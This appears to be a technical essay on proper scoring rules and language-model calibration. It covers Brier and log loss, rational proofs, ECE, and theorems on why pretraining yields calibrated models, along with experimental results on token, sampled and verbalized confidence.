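# Language-model calibration as a test of proper scoring rules

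## Paying for a probability, and the three ways a language model reports one

A proper scoring rule is a formula for paying someone who states a probability. The payment depends on the number they state and on what then happens, and they earn the most on average by stating the probability they actually believe. Meteorologists worked on such rules in the mid-twentieth century to grade weather forecasts. Economists, psychologists and statisticians later used them to get experts to report probabilities honestly.

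Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce probabilities, one for every possible next word of a text. Developers first train them with a proper scoring rule, the log loss, and then usually train them further with rewards of a different kind. Researchers have often found models well calibrated after the first stage (about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true) and overconfident after the second. Language models are therefore a good place to test an old claim from the theory of elicitation, which studies how to draw out what people believe. The claim is that a reporter rewarded by a proper scoring rule will report what it believes. If this holds for trained models, developers can use proper scoring rules to get honest probabilities from them.

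### How the payment works

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) began with a complaint about how forecasts were graded at the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather, so they wrote down something other than what they expected. Brier proposed a score that gave forecasters no reason to do this. Suppose it rains on 3 days out of 10 and the forecaster cannot tell which days are more likely to be wet. The best constant forecast is then 30%, which scores 0.42 (lower is better), against 0.44 for saying 20% every day. A forecaster who wrote down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the figure in use today.

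In the modern form, let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, let $p$ be the probability the reporter believes, and let $q$ be the one they state. The Brier score is $(q-Y)^2$. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: $-\ln q$ if the event occurs, $-\ln(1-q)$ if it does not. Both are losses, so a payment is the same thing with the sign reversed. For the Brier score the proof that honesty pays takes three lines:

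$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[(q-Y)^2] &= p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\\
&= q^2-2pq+p\\
&= (q-p)^2+p(1-p).
\end{aligned}
$$

The reporter cannot change $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q=p$. Someone who believes 0.7 might wonder whether to report a higher number to sound more certain.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
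| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The last column shows the problem with scoring people by the distance between their number and the outcome. Under that rule, anyone who believes 0.7 does best by claiming certainty, though the rule looks sensible. The Brier score and log loss both make 0.7 the best report, but they penalize bad reports differently. A false claim of certainty gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an unlimited penalty under log loss.

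Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave the definitions that later work mostly cites from the 2007 journal version. A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the reporter's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. There are infinitely many such rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with describing their general form for finitely many outcomes in 1956. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest reporter's expected score is a strictly convex function of their belief. A reporter who believes $p$ but states $q$ has an expected score equal to the height at $p$ of the line tangent to this curve at $q$. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at $q$, so misreporting lowers the expected score. For the Brier score, signed so that higher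 is better, the curve is $-p(1-p)$. A reporter who believes 0.7 has an expected score of −0.21 if they state 0.7 and −0.25 if they state 0.9.

Adding a constant to the payment keeps a proper scoring rule proper. Meteorologists rescale a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast to compare places with different weather, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that this generally makes the score improper. Anyone who builds a reward by combining a proper score with other terms has to check whether the combination is still proper.

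The algebra also leaves some conditions unstated. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 article on eliciting personal probabilities, the other classic source, ends with a section on practical difficulties. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary, quotes that section at length. Large payments distort reports, because people do not value money in proportion to its amount and adjust their numbers accordingly. The outcome also has to be observed whatever the report was. If an oil company drills only where its geologist is optimistic, nobody learns whether the wells the geologist advised against would have produced oil, so the payment for those reports never comes due. Savage defined the expert broadly, as "a mechanism, possibly with human components", that generates numbers for someone else to use.

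### Paying for an answer nobody can check

The most ambitious use of the idea comes from theoretical computer science. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) imagined Arthur, who has an ordinary computer, and Merlin, who can compute anything but cares only about money. Arthur has a logical formula with $n$ yes-or-no variables and wants to know how many of the $2^n$ possible settings make it true. When $n$ is large, he can't feasibly count them or check Merlin's count.

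Merlin sends a number $y$, and Arthur treats $y/2^n$ as Merlin's stated probability that a random setting makes the formula true. Arthur then draws one setting at random, evaluates the formula on it, which is quick, and records $b=1$ if the formula is true and $b=0$ otherwise. He pays Merlin $2-2(b-y/2^n)^2$, which is Brier's original rule shifted upward so that the payment is never negative. Log loss would also be proper, but it is unbounded and Arthur's budget is fixed. If there are three variables and 5 of the 8 settings work, Merlin expects about 1.531 for answering 5 and exactly 1.5 for answering 6, so he answers 5.

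Arthur learns the count from a single message and a single random draw without verifying it, so he relies on Merlin being able to compute it and wanting the largest payment. Azar explained to MIT News that cheating in this kind of proof lowers the prover's payment, instead of getting him caught as it would in an ordinary interactive proof. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) likewise describes a prover who may lie, but only to raise his payment.

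Miscounting by one lowers Merlin's expected payment by $2/4^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables. That is $0.031 with three variables and less than two trillionths of a dollar with twenty. A perfect maximizer still gives the exact count, but a reporter that maximizes only approximately has almost no incentive to do so, and approximate maximization is the most anyone should expect of a neural network.

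### Checking many reports at once

A few hundred outcomes can refute a forecast of 70%, though no single outcome can. A set of reports is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and ECE is the average absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Here is an invented set of 100 answers.

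| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is $0.2\times0.10+0.3\times0.15+0.5\times0.15=0.14$. The reporter is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but these errors do not cancel because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error.

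ECE has two well-known weaknesses. First, it doesn't measure whether the reporter can tell good answers from bad ones. This reporter is right 71% of the time overall, so saying "71%" every time would bring the ECE to zero while telling the listener nothing about any particular answer. Researchers therefore often add AUROC, the chance that a correct answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means no discrimination. Second, a tiny change in the reported probabilities can change ECE sharply. If half of a set of claims are true and every claim is given 0.5, the ECE is zero. If the true claims are instead given 0.501 and the false ones 0.499, with a bin boundary at 0.5, the ECE rises to 0.499. Differences of a point or two between published ECE figures therefore deserve little weight. Calibration also doesn't establish whether a report is truthful, meaning equal to the reporter's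 own belief, because a number can match the frequencies without matching the belief.

### What each stage of training scores

Pretraining comes first. The data is mostly text that people wrote for other purposes, such as web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word-piece) that might come next, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did. This is log loss with tens of thousands of possible outcomes instead of two, and the ideal report is the true frequency with which each token follows the preceding text. Minimizing this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which Gneiting and Raftery treat as a special case of fitting a model by a proper score. The loss depends on which token the writer used, not on whether the writer was right. A model that has only been pretrained is called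 a base model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a base model more like an assistant, usually after further training by log loss on example replies. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then generates new replies, and the reward model gives each whole reply a single score for how much a reader is likely to approve of it. An optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2-Base with its RLHF-tuned counterpart, Llama 2-Chat.

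Developers of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). People supply questions with known answers, typically in mathematics or programming, and the model attempts them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reward as 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The formula does not include a stated probability, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of.

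### Three places to read a probability

There are at least three ways to get a probability from a language model, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts earlier research along these lines. Token probability is the probability the network computes for the words of its answer. Sampled-answer frequency is the share of repeated runs on one question that end in the same answer. Verbalized confidence is a probability the model writes out as text, such as "80%".

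Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Tanzania, which is Dodoma, though many people would guess Dar es Salaam. The figures here are made up. The model reasons before answering in each of ten runs, and it answers Dodoma six times and Dar es Salaam four times, so the sampled-answer frequency of Dodoma is 0.6. In one of the six runs, the reasoning includes the sentence "the government moved to Dodoma", and after that sentence the token probability of "Dodoma" is 0.98. When the user asks how sure it is, the model writes "90%". If the user gives the model only the question, the probability that the reply opens with "Dodoma" might be 0.3, because much of the remaining probability goes to openings such as "The capital is".

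All four numbers can be correct readings of the same network. The 0.98 is the probability of a word given the preceding text, including reasoning in which the model has already settled on an answer. Averaged over many runs, these probabilities come to about 0.6, which is the sampled frequency. Only the "90%" reads as a claim about Tanzania. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the probability of the answer tokens was a poor guide to how often answers were correct, because the model had usually settled on its answer during the reasoning.

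Researchers usually treat sampled frequency as confidence in the most common answer, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does after grouping answers by meaning. This can make a model look underconfident even when its answers contain no statement of doubt. If a model reaches the right answer in 70% of runs on every question in a set, its most common answer will nearly always be right, but the confidence assigned to that answer will be only about 0.7.

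The token probability of an answer can depend heavily on the context in which it is read. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question sets. They fixed each model's answer and written confidence, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ordering of answers by token score also changed, raising its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of written confidence stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change of context reversed whether token probability or written confidence had the lower ECE, by a margin larger than the statistical noise.

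These were short answers without a chain of thought, from models of at most 9 billion parameters, though the shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion. The shift partly explains why earlier studies disagreed. Kim and Kang cite one that favoured written confidence, one that favoured token probability on less common questions, and one that favoured agreement among samples. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found written confidence the less reliable channel and the more prone to overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work showing that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without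 knowing which channel the researchers read and what text came before it.

The three kinds of training affect these channels very unevenly. Pretraining applies a proper scoring rule, log loss, directly to token probabilities. This affects sampled frequencies indirectly, because each run is a series of draws from those probabilities, and it barely affects written confidence. When a web page contains the words "I'm 80% sure", log loss rewards the model for predicting that the writer would put "80", regardless of the merits of the writer's claim. In RLHF, a written "80%" is part of the reply and is rewarded according to how the reward model scores replies that sound like that. RLVR scores only the final answer, so it affects how often runs end in each answer and may change written confidence only as a side effect.

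### An agent and a trained network

The theorem about proper scoring rules concerns an agent that has a belief, knows how it will be paid, and picks the report with the highest expected payment. A trained model fits this description loosely. Instead of paying it, developers compute a loss or a reward from its outputs and repeatedly shift its parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Its later reports result from these updates, which the theorem does not cover.

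Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) formalize part of the difficulty in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* The true probabilities minimize a proper loss over all possible predictors, but no one can search all of them. Training searches a restricted family of networks and finds approximate local minima at best, and even the predictor with the lowest loss in that family can be badly calibrated. There is also no agreed way to identify the belief that a language model's written "90%" should match, whereas Merlin's belief is a count, fixed before any payment comes up. The obvious candidates for the model's belief, token probability and sampled frequency, disagree with each other and shift under the same training that is supposed to make the report honest.

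Savage thought that payments might train the person reporting a probability as well as motivate them. He wrote that people who practised on themselves with scoring rules generally felt it helped them arrive at their own probabilities faster and more accurately, but he suspected that this would be hard to test by experiment. Testing it with a language model is much easier, because the developer chooses the scoring rule and the number of practice rounds, and can ask the model the same questions before and after practice.

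## Why minimizing log loss makes a pretrained model calibrated

Log loss is proper, but that alone doesn't explain why base models are calibrated, because training never reaches the best of all possible predictors. Even logistic regression, a much simpler model, can be miscalibrated when it minimizes log loss, as Błasiok and colleagues show with a small example. Their example contradicts the user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, which states that logistic regression returns well-calibrated probabilities by default because it directly optimizes log loss.

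In their example, a point $x$ on a line belongs to class 0 or class 1 with equal chance. Points of class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and points of class 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can't fit these steps because it produces only S-shaped curves or, as a special case, a flat line. The curve with the lowest log loss rises from 50% at $x=0$ to about 81% at $x=1$, although only half the points in that range belong to class 1. When this model gives class 1 a probability of 75%, the point belongs to class 1 only half the time. A flat line at 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but the S-curve has a lower log loss because it predicts better overall.

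### Re-mapping the outputs

Błasiok and colleagues replace the global optimum with a condition that a real model might meet, called local loss optimality. A model meets it if no fixed function applied to its output probabilities would lower its expected loss. Such a re-mapping might change every 70% to 60% and every 20% to 25%, and it depends only on the probability, not on the question. "Local" refers to these re-mappings, not to the usual condition that the gradient is zero. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss and with every re-mapping allowed, a model is locally loss-optimal exactly when it is perfectly calibrated.

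The proof sorts cases by the probability the model gave them. Suppose that 70% of the events in the 70% group happen. Then 70% is the best single number for that group, because the loss is proper, and no re-mapping can improve on it. If only 60% happen, the best single number is 60%, and a function that turns 70% into 60% lowers the average log loss in the group:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{at 70\%:}\quad & -0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696\\
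\text{at 60\%:}\quad & -0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673
\end{aligned}
$$

A forecaster minimizes expected log loss by reporting the probability they believe. The same theorem applies to a group of cases that receive the same prediction, with the group's observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief, so average loss is lowest when the prediction equals that frequency. The argument requires only that training find this improvement, not that the model believe anything or want a low loss.

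A model can be calibrated without knowing much. If it always states the overall average, no re-mapping of its outputs will lower its loss, though a better-informed model would have a far lower loss. Minimizing the loss produces calibration if re-mapping a model's outputs always gives another model in the same family. A decision tree sorts cases into leaves and gives each leaf a number, so re-mapping its outputs only changes those numbers and produces another tree of the same shape. Choosing the numbers that minimize the loss therefore leaves the tree calibrated, however crude its splits are. Logistic regression does not meet this condition because it cannot represent the function that turns its S-curve into a staircase.

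Neural networks fall somewhere between the two. They can't compute arbitrarily jagged re-mappings, and nobody expects them to be perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average product of the forecasting error and any slowly varying function of the forecast with values between −1 and 1. Unlike ECE, it doesn't jump when the forecasts shift by a hair. For log loss they consider re-mappings that change the log-odds of a forecast smoothly and by a limited amount. If $G$ is the largest reduction in loss from such a re-mapping, and $E$ is the smooth calibration error in its log-odds version, then

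$$
2E^2\le G\le 4E .
$$

A model that always says 70% and is right 60% of the time has $E=0.1$ and $G=0.0226$, just above the lower limit of 0.02. Since the lower limit depends on the square of $E$, a fairly large calibration error can add very little to the loss. Here an error of ten points adds about 3%, and an error of one point would add roughly a hundredth of that. The loss is flat near its minimum, as Merlin's payment was near the true count, so we should expect training to remove large calibration errors and leave small ones.

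### Why large networks leave little to gain

The theorem connects calibration with local loss optimality but doesn't establish that any trained network is locally optimal. Błasiok and colleagues offer arguments of varying rigour for that. A neural network can easily compute a smooth function of one number with a few extra layers. If such a function would noticeably lower the loss of a state-of-the-art network, its developers would probably have already achieved that reduction by training it longer or making it slightly deeper.

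They can prove one version of this. Suppose that training minimizes squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the network's complexity, and that adding a re-mapping raises the complexity by at most one unit, as an extra layer might. Then no re-mapping can reduce the squared loss of the minimizing network by more than $\lambda$, since the re-mapped network would otherwise have a lower total. The minimizing network's smooth calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. It is an open hypothesis that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, behaves like this kind of minimization. Their most direct account of the algorithm is that a re-mapping is an easy update for it to find, but they describe this account as informal and speculative.

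Developers also trained the image classifiers of the mid-2010s on log loss, yet many of those networks were badly overconfident. The developers went through a small set of labelled images many times, until the networks fitted nearly every label. Because the networks were almost always right on those images, adjusting their probabilities towards caution would not have lowered the training loss, though it would have lowered the loss on new images. Calibration on new cases requires local optimality on new cases, and a language model comes closer to that because its training set is so large that each batch of text is mostly new to it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, adds that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often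 keep training as the held-out loss gets worse.

This explanation was proposed after the results were known, but it accounts for both the failures and the successes, and the scoring rule was proper in both cases. It also implies a direct test, which *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes. The test fits a re-mapping of a fixed language model's predictions on half of a set of held-out texts, then measures how much the re-mapping reduces log loss on the other half. Any reduction shows that the calibration error, measured in units of log loss, is at least that large. Finding no reduction shows much less, because a more flexible re-mapping might have produced one. This problem is worse for models that choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so part of the test uses small models that predict text one byte at a time, with 256 possible outcomes.

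### The derivative of the loss

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar conclusion with a few lines of calculus. Let $p$ be the distribution of texts in the training data and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Their measure of miscalibration is

$$
\delta=|\hat p(A)-p(A)|,
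$$

the difference between how often the model generates a text from this set and how often such a text turns up in the data. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The log loss becomes

$$
L(s)=L(1)-p(A)\ln s+\ln\bigl(1-\hat p(A)+s\,\hat p(A)\bigr).
$$

The middle term is the gain on texts that really do belong to $A$, and the last term is the cost of the rescaling. Differentiating and setting $s=1$, which is the model as it stands, gives

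$$
L'(1)=\hat p(A)-p(A).
$$

So $\delta$ is the size of the slope. If the model puts 70% of its probability on $A$ and only 60% of the data falls in $A$, the slope is 0.1, and lowering $s$ reduces the loss. The minimum is at $s=9/14$, or about 0.64, which lowers the model's 70% to 60%. If the network can approximate this simple rescaling, $\delta$ will be small even at a local minimum of the loss.

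The measure is weak because it compares the model with the data at a single threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of confidence. A model that gives all texts the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero even though it has learned nothing about language. The derivation is useful because it shows that training only has to stop at a point where one particular kind of adjustment no longer lowers the loss, even if it hasn't found the true distribution.

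### Calibrated models must make some errors

Kalai and colleagues sought this result to explain why language models write plausible falsehoods. The core of the argument comes from an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which proved that a calibrated base model must generate false statements at a certain rate, even if its training data contains no errors.

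Some facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody can work them out from other facts. What a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday is an example. Suppose that 20% of the arbitrary facts in the training data appear there exactly once. A classical estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses this share to predict that the next fact from the same source will be new about 20% of the time. A model whose output matches the source must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to claims that are missing from its training data, and it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so for birthdays nearly all of that 20% goes to false claims.

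Formally, the rate of false statements is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are small when possible falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training set is large. The bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that nobody prompts the model, and that facts missing from the data are, on average, equally likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know".

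A model is calibrated in this sense if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. Kalai and Vempala defined calibration over pieces of information because a model can be calibrated on individual words and still produce nonsense. The language models of the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two were naturally calibrated word by word, but mostly produced gibberish.

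The bound on errors subtracts miscalibration, so a model can avoid errors by being miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, and its output looks nothing like the training data. There is also no statistical reason for a calibrated model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent the titles of books that appear many times in its training data, so the theorem explains only some of the errors users see.

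The errors come from sampling, so they aren't a reason to distrust log loss as a source of calibrated probabilities. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays represents its uncertainty correctly. When a user asks for the date, the software draws one of the 365 and prints it, so the user sees a specific birthday without its 1-in-365 probability.

### Grouping answers by meaning

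Log loss scores the probabilities a model gives to tokens, but a user usually wants to know how likely an answer is to be right. These probabilities can differ when an answer can be worded in several ways. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" mean the same thing but begin with different tokens. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the probability of the letter "B" is the probability of the answer. For open questions, no theory explained why training on tokens should calibrate whole answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues set out to develop one.

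They define a function that sorts every possible reply to a question into classes, one for each meaning. The model's probability for a class is the sum of its probabilities for all the replies in it. In practice, they estimate this by running the model many times and counting the replies in each class. The confidence on a question is the probability of the most probable class, and the answer counts as correct if that class contains the reference answer. The model is calibrated by meaning if, among questions with 70% confidence, the most probable class is correct 70% of the time.

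Their central theorem is an equivalence like that of Błasiok and colleagues. It concerns adjustments that, for a question on which the model has confidence $c$, multiply the probability of every reply in the largest class by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and rescale the other probabilities so that the total is 1. The function $\tau$ can take any value between −1 and 1 at each level of confidence, so an adjustment might lower the largest class's probability wherever confidence is 70% and raise it wherever confidence is 40%. A model is perfectly calibrated by meaning exactly when no choice of $\tau$ lowers its log loss on the questions and reference answers.

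The calculation behind this is the one in Kalai and colleagues with the leading answer in the place of $A$. Take all the questions with confidence $c$, let $a$ be the share on which the leading answer is correct, and write $t$ for $\tau(c)$. The adjustment changes the average log loss on those questions by

$$
\ln(1-c+c\,e^{t})-a\,t .
$$

At $t=0$ the slope of this expression is $c-a$, the amount of overconfidence. The expression is convex in $t$, so if the slope is zero, no adjustment lowers the loss, and otherwise some small adjustment does. Different wordings of the same answer don't affect the result, because the adjustment multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. The full theorem also covers models that are nearly calibrated, other proper losses, and some other notions of calibration.

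### Predicting one's own answer

To lower its loss in this way, a network has to carry out the adjustment while producing one token at a time, and this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model gives 70% to Canberra as the capital of Australia and 30% to Sydney, and on questions with 70% confidence it is right only 60% of the time. It should multiply every Canberra reply by 9/14. Its reply can open in three ways, with these invented probabilities:

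| First word | Probability now | Chance that the reply ends in "Canberra" | Multiply by | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The factor for "The" depends on how likely a reply that begins with "The" is to end in "Canberra". The same is true at every later word until the name appears. So before it writes anything, the network has to compute how its reply is likely to end, but not which city is really the capital. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these intermediate probabilities are available, a small and shallow circuit on top of the model can turn the original next-token probabilities into the adjusted ones.

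This gives them a chain of three steps from training to calibration, with uneven support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If the model can predict the distribution of its own answers, the adjustments are easy for it to learn | Proof that they are easy to represent, but not that training will find them |
| A base model has already made every adjustment that is easy to learn and would lower its loss | An assumption, with a proof of a weaker relative |
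| If no adjustment of the leading answer lowers the loss, the model is calibrated by meaning | Full proof |

The weaker result in the middle row is a theorem from 2024. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then those adjustments cannot lower the loss of the best network in a family of slightly larger ones. Applying this to a trained model still requires assuming that training finds the lowest loss in the family. The assumption itself is modest, since a model could satisfy it and still be far from the best possible model. But the whole argument depends on it, and its terms, especially "easy to learn", have no exact definition yet. Nakkiran and colleagues call the whole chain a conjecture and support it with experiments.

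According to the theory, base models should be calibrated on questions they answer immediately, whatever the wording or the size of the model. They may lose calibration when they reason at length before answering, because a model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its answer at the outset. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training on a reward that isn't a proper loss.

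### Over 650 evaluations

To test these predictions, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open questions: grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), mathematics problems, mostly at competition level (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models found them hard (SimpleQA). Each prompt began with five worked examples in one of three styles, which led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after a chain of reasoning. The researchers took up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 replies to each at the standard temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They used simple text matching to extract the final answers to most mathematical questions. For the rest,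 they used another language model to extract the answers and group them by meaning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. Calibration was similar whether they replied in a word or a sentence, as one would expect if it depends on grouping replies by meaning. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error across models. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its replies also vary more. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size, so the lack of a size effect may hold only for this measure.

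The method has two limitations. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE and fixed the amount of smoothing at 0.05. By the bound they quote, a model that scores zero could still be up to 0.05 away from perfect calibration. Some models, especially from the Qwen family, also reasoned through mathematical problems even when prompted for only the answer, and the researchers removed those replies by discarding any that were too long. Neither limitation seems likely to overturn a pattern this regular across so many models.

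Models that had gone through further training were often miscalibrated, usually in the direction of overconfidence.

### When the model reasons first

Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models underconfident on both sets of mathematical problems, although the same models were calibrated when they answered immediately. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was nearly always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others.

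Part of this comes from scoring only the most common answer, which is usually right more often than a single run is. But it is also a real departure from what minimizing log loss should produce. The reference solutions all end in the right answer, so a model that shifted probability towards its own most common answer would have a lower loss on them. However, it would have to start shifting in the first line of its reasoning, before it had computed the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning is useful because it lets the model do more computation than it could do at once, and that this is also why the argument for calibration fails.

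They then tested the condition itself with a probe, a Qwen2.5 base model trained to state, directly after the question, the final answer that the original model would have given. They trained probes at five model sizes using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable parameters to a network and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training data for each question were the original model's own 50 answers, right or wrong. They measured how far the probe's distribution of answers was from the original model's on 2,000 held-out GSM8K questions. Five model sizes and three reply styles gave 15 combinations.

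The model was well calibrated when the probe could easily predict its answers, and its calibration error was high when the probe could not. The poorly predicted cases were the five with chain-of-thought reasoning and the smallest model when it replied in sentences. The result is attractive because the probe never uses a correct answer, so it predicts calibration from the model's behaviour alone. But the evidence comes from one family of models on one set of questions, and most of the pattern is a difference between cases with and without reasoning. Reasoning could affect calibration in other ways. The smallest model replying in sentences is therefore the most informative case, because its answers were hard to predict and it was poorly calibrated without any reasoning.

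*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of measuring confidence in long answers, using 685,000 replies from up to 20 models on seven sets of questions, mostly scientific. It reports that only one of them, agreement among sampled answers, was well calibrated even after long reasoning. The paper presents this as an extension of the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues, which is odd because the theory gives no reason to expect it and the earlier experiments found the opposite on mathematics, including on GSM8K, which both studies used.

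The conflict is hard to resolve from the two papers. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this comparison because they did poorly on tasks that need long answers, so the results don't test the theory's claims about base models. They sampled 10 replies per prompt, while Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50. For multiple-choice questions, they asked about each option separately, which adds many wrong options that a competent model correctly rejects. One of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which is also high for a consistently underconfident model if its accuracy rises with its confidence, though they also plot the curves and report ECE. The theory predicts calibration under certain conditions but doesn't rule it out elsewhere. If the finding holds up, some other process must be producing calibration in reasoning models, and nobody has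 yet identified it.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorems apply only to the distribution of text on which the model trained. Base models aren't trained only on trivia questions, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training data is broad enough for the model to behave as if it had trained on each set of questions. They expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. The usual answer to these questions in ordinary text is often wrong, so a base model that is miscalibrated on them would be consistent with the theory. The assumption is reasonable, but without an independent test of which questions resemble the training data, it also makes failures easy to excuse.

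The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its answer to each of 100 questions, 50 about geography and 50 about chemistry, and gets 90% of the geography and 50% of the chemistry right. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set but badly calibrated on each half. To be calibrated on both halves, the model would have to learn adjustments that depend on the subject as well as on its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this should happen when the model can easily tell the groups apart, as it can with their four sets of questions. Their argument does not cover groups that the model cannot recognize. It also applies only to the model's confidence in its leading answer, because calibrating the entire distribution of answers would require more adjustments than a model can learn.

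Other kinds of calibration don't follow automatically either. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines whether a model's uncertainty in the text it generates matches its log loss on human-written text. Base models generally did worse on this measure than their instruction-tuned versions, the reverse of the pattern for confidence in answers. The exception was Llama 3, where the researchers suspected a fault in how the software split text into tokens.

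The largest gap concerns confidence that the model states in its text, which pretraining fits only to what writers tend to say. The adjustments in the theorems change an answer's probability, but none ties the stated number to whether the answer is true. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the difference on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. For six base models, they read the probability of each answer letter. In separate prompts, they gave the model each option as a proposed answer. They then either asked whether it was correct and read the probability of the word "true", or had the model write a percentage. The figures are ECE.

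| Base model | Answer letter | Probability of "true" | Written percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.456 |
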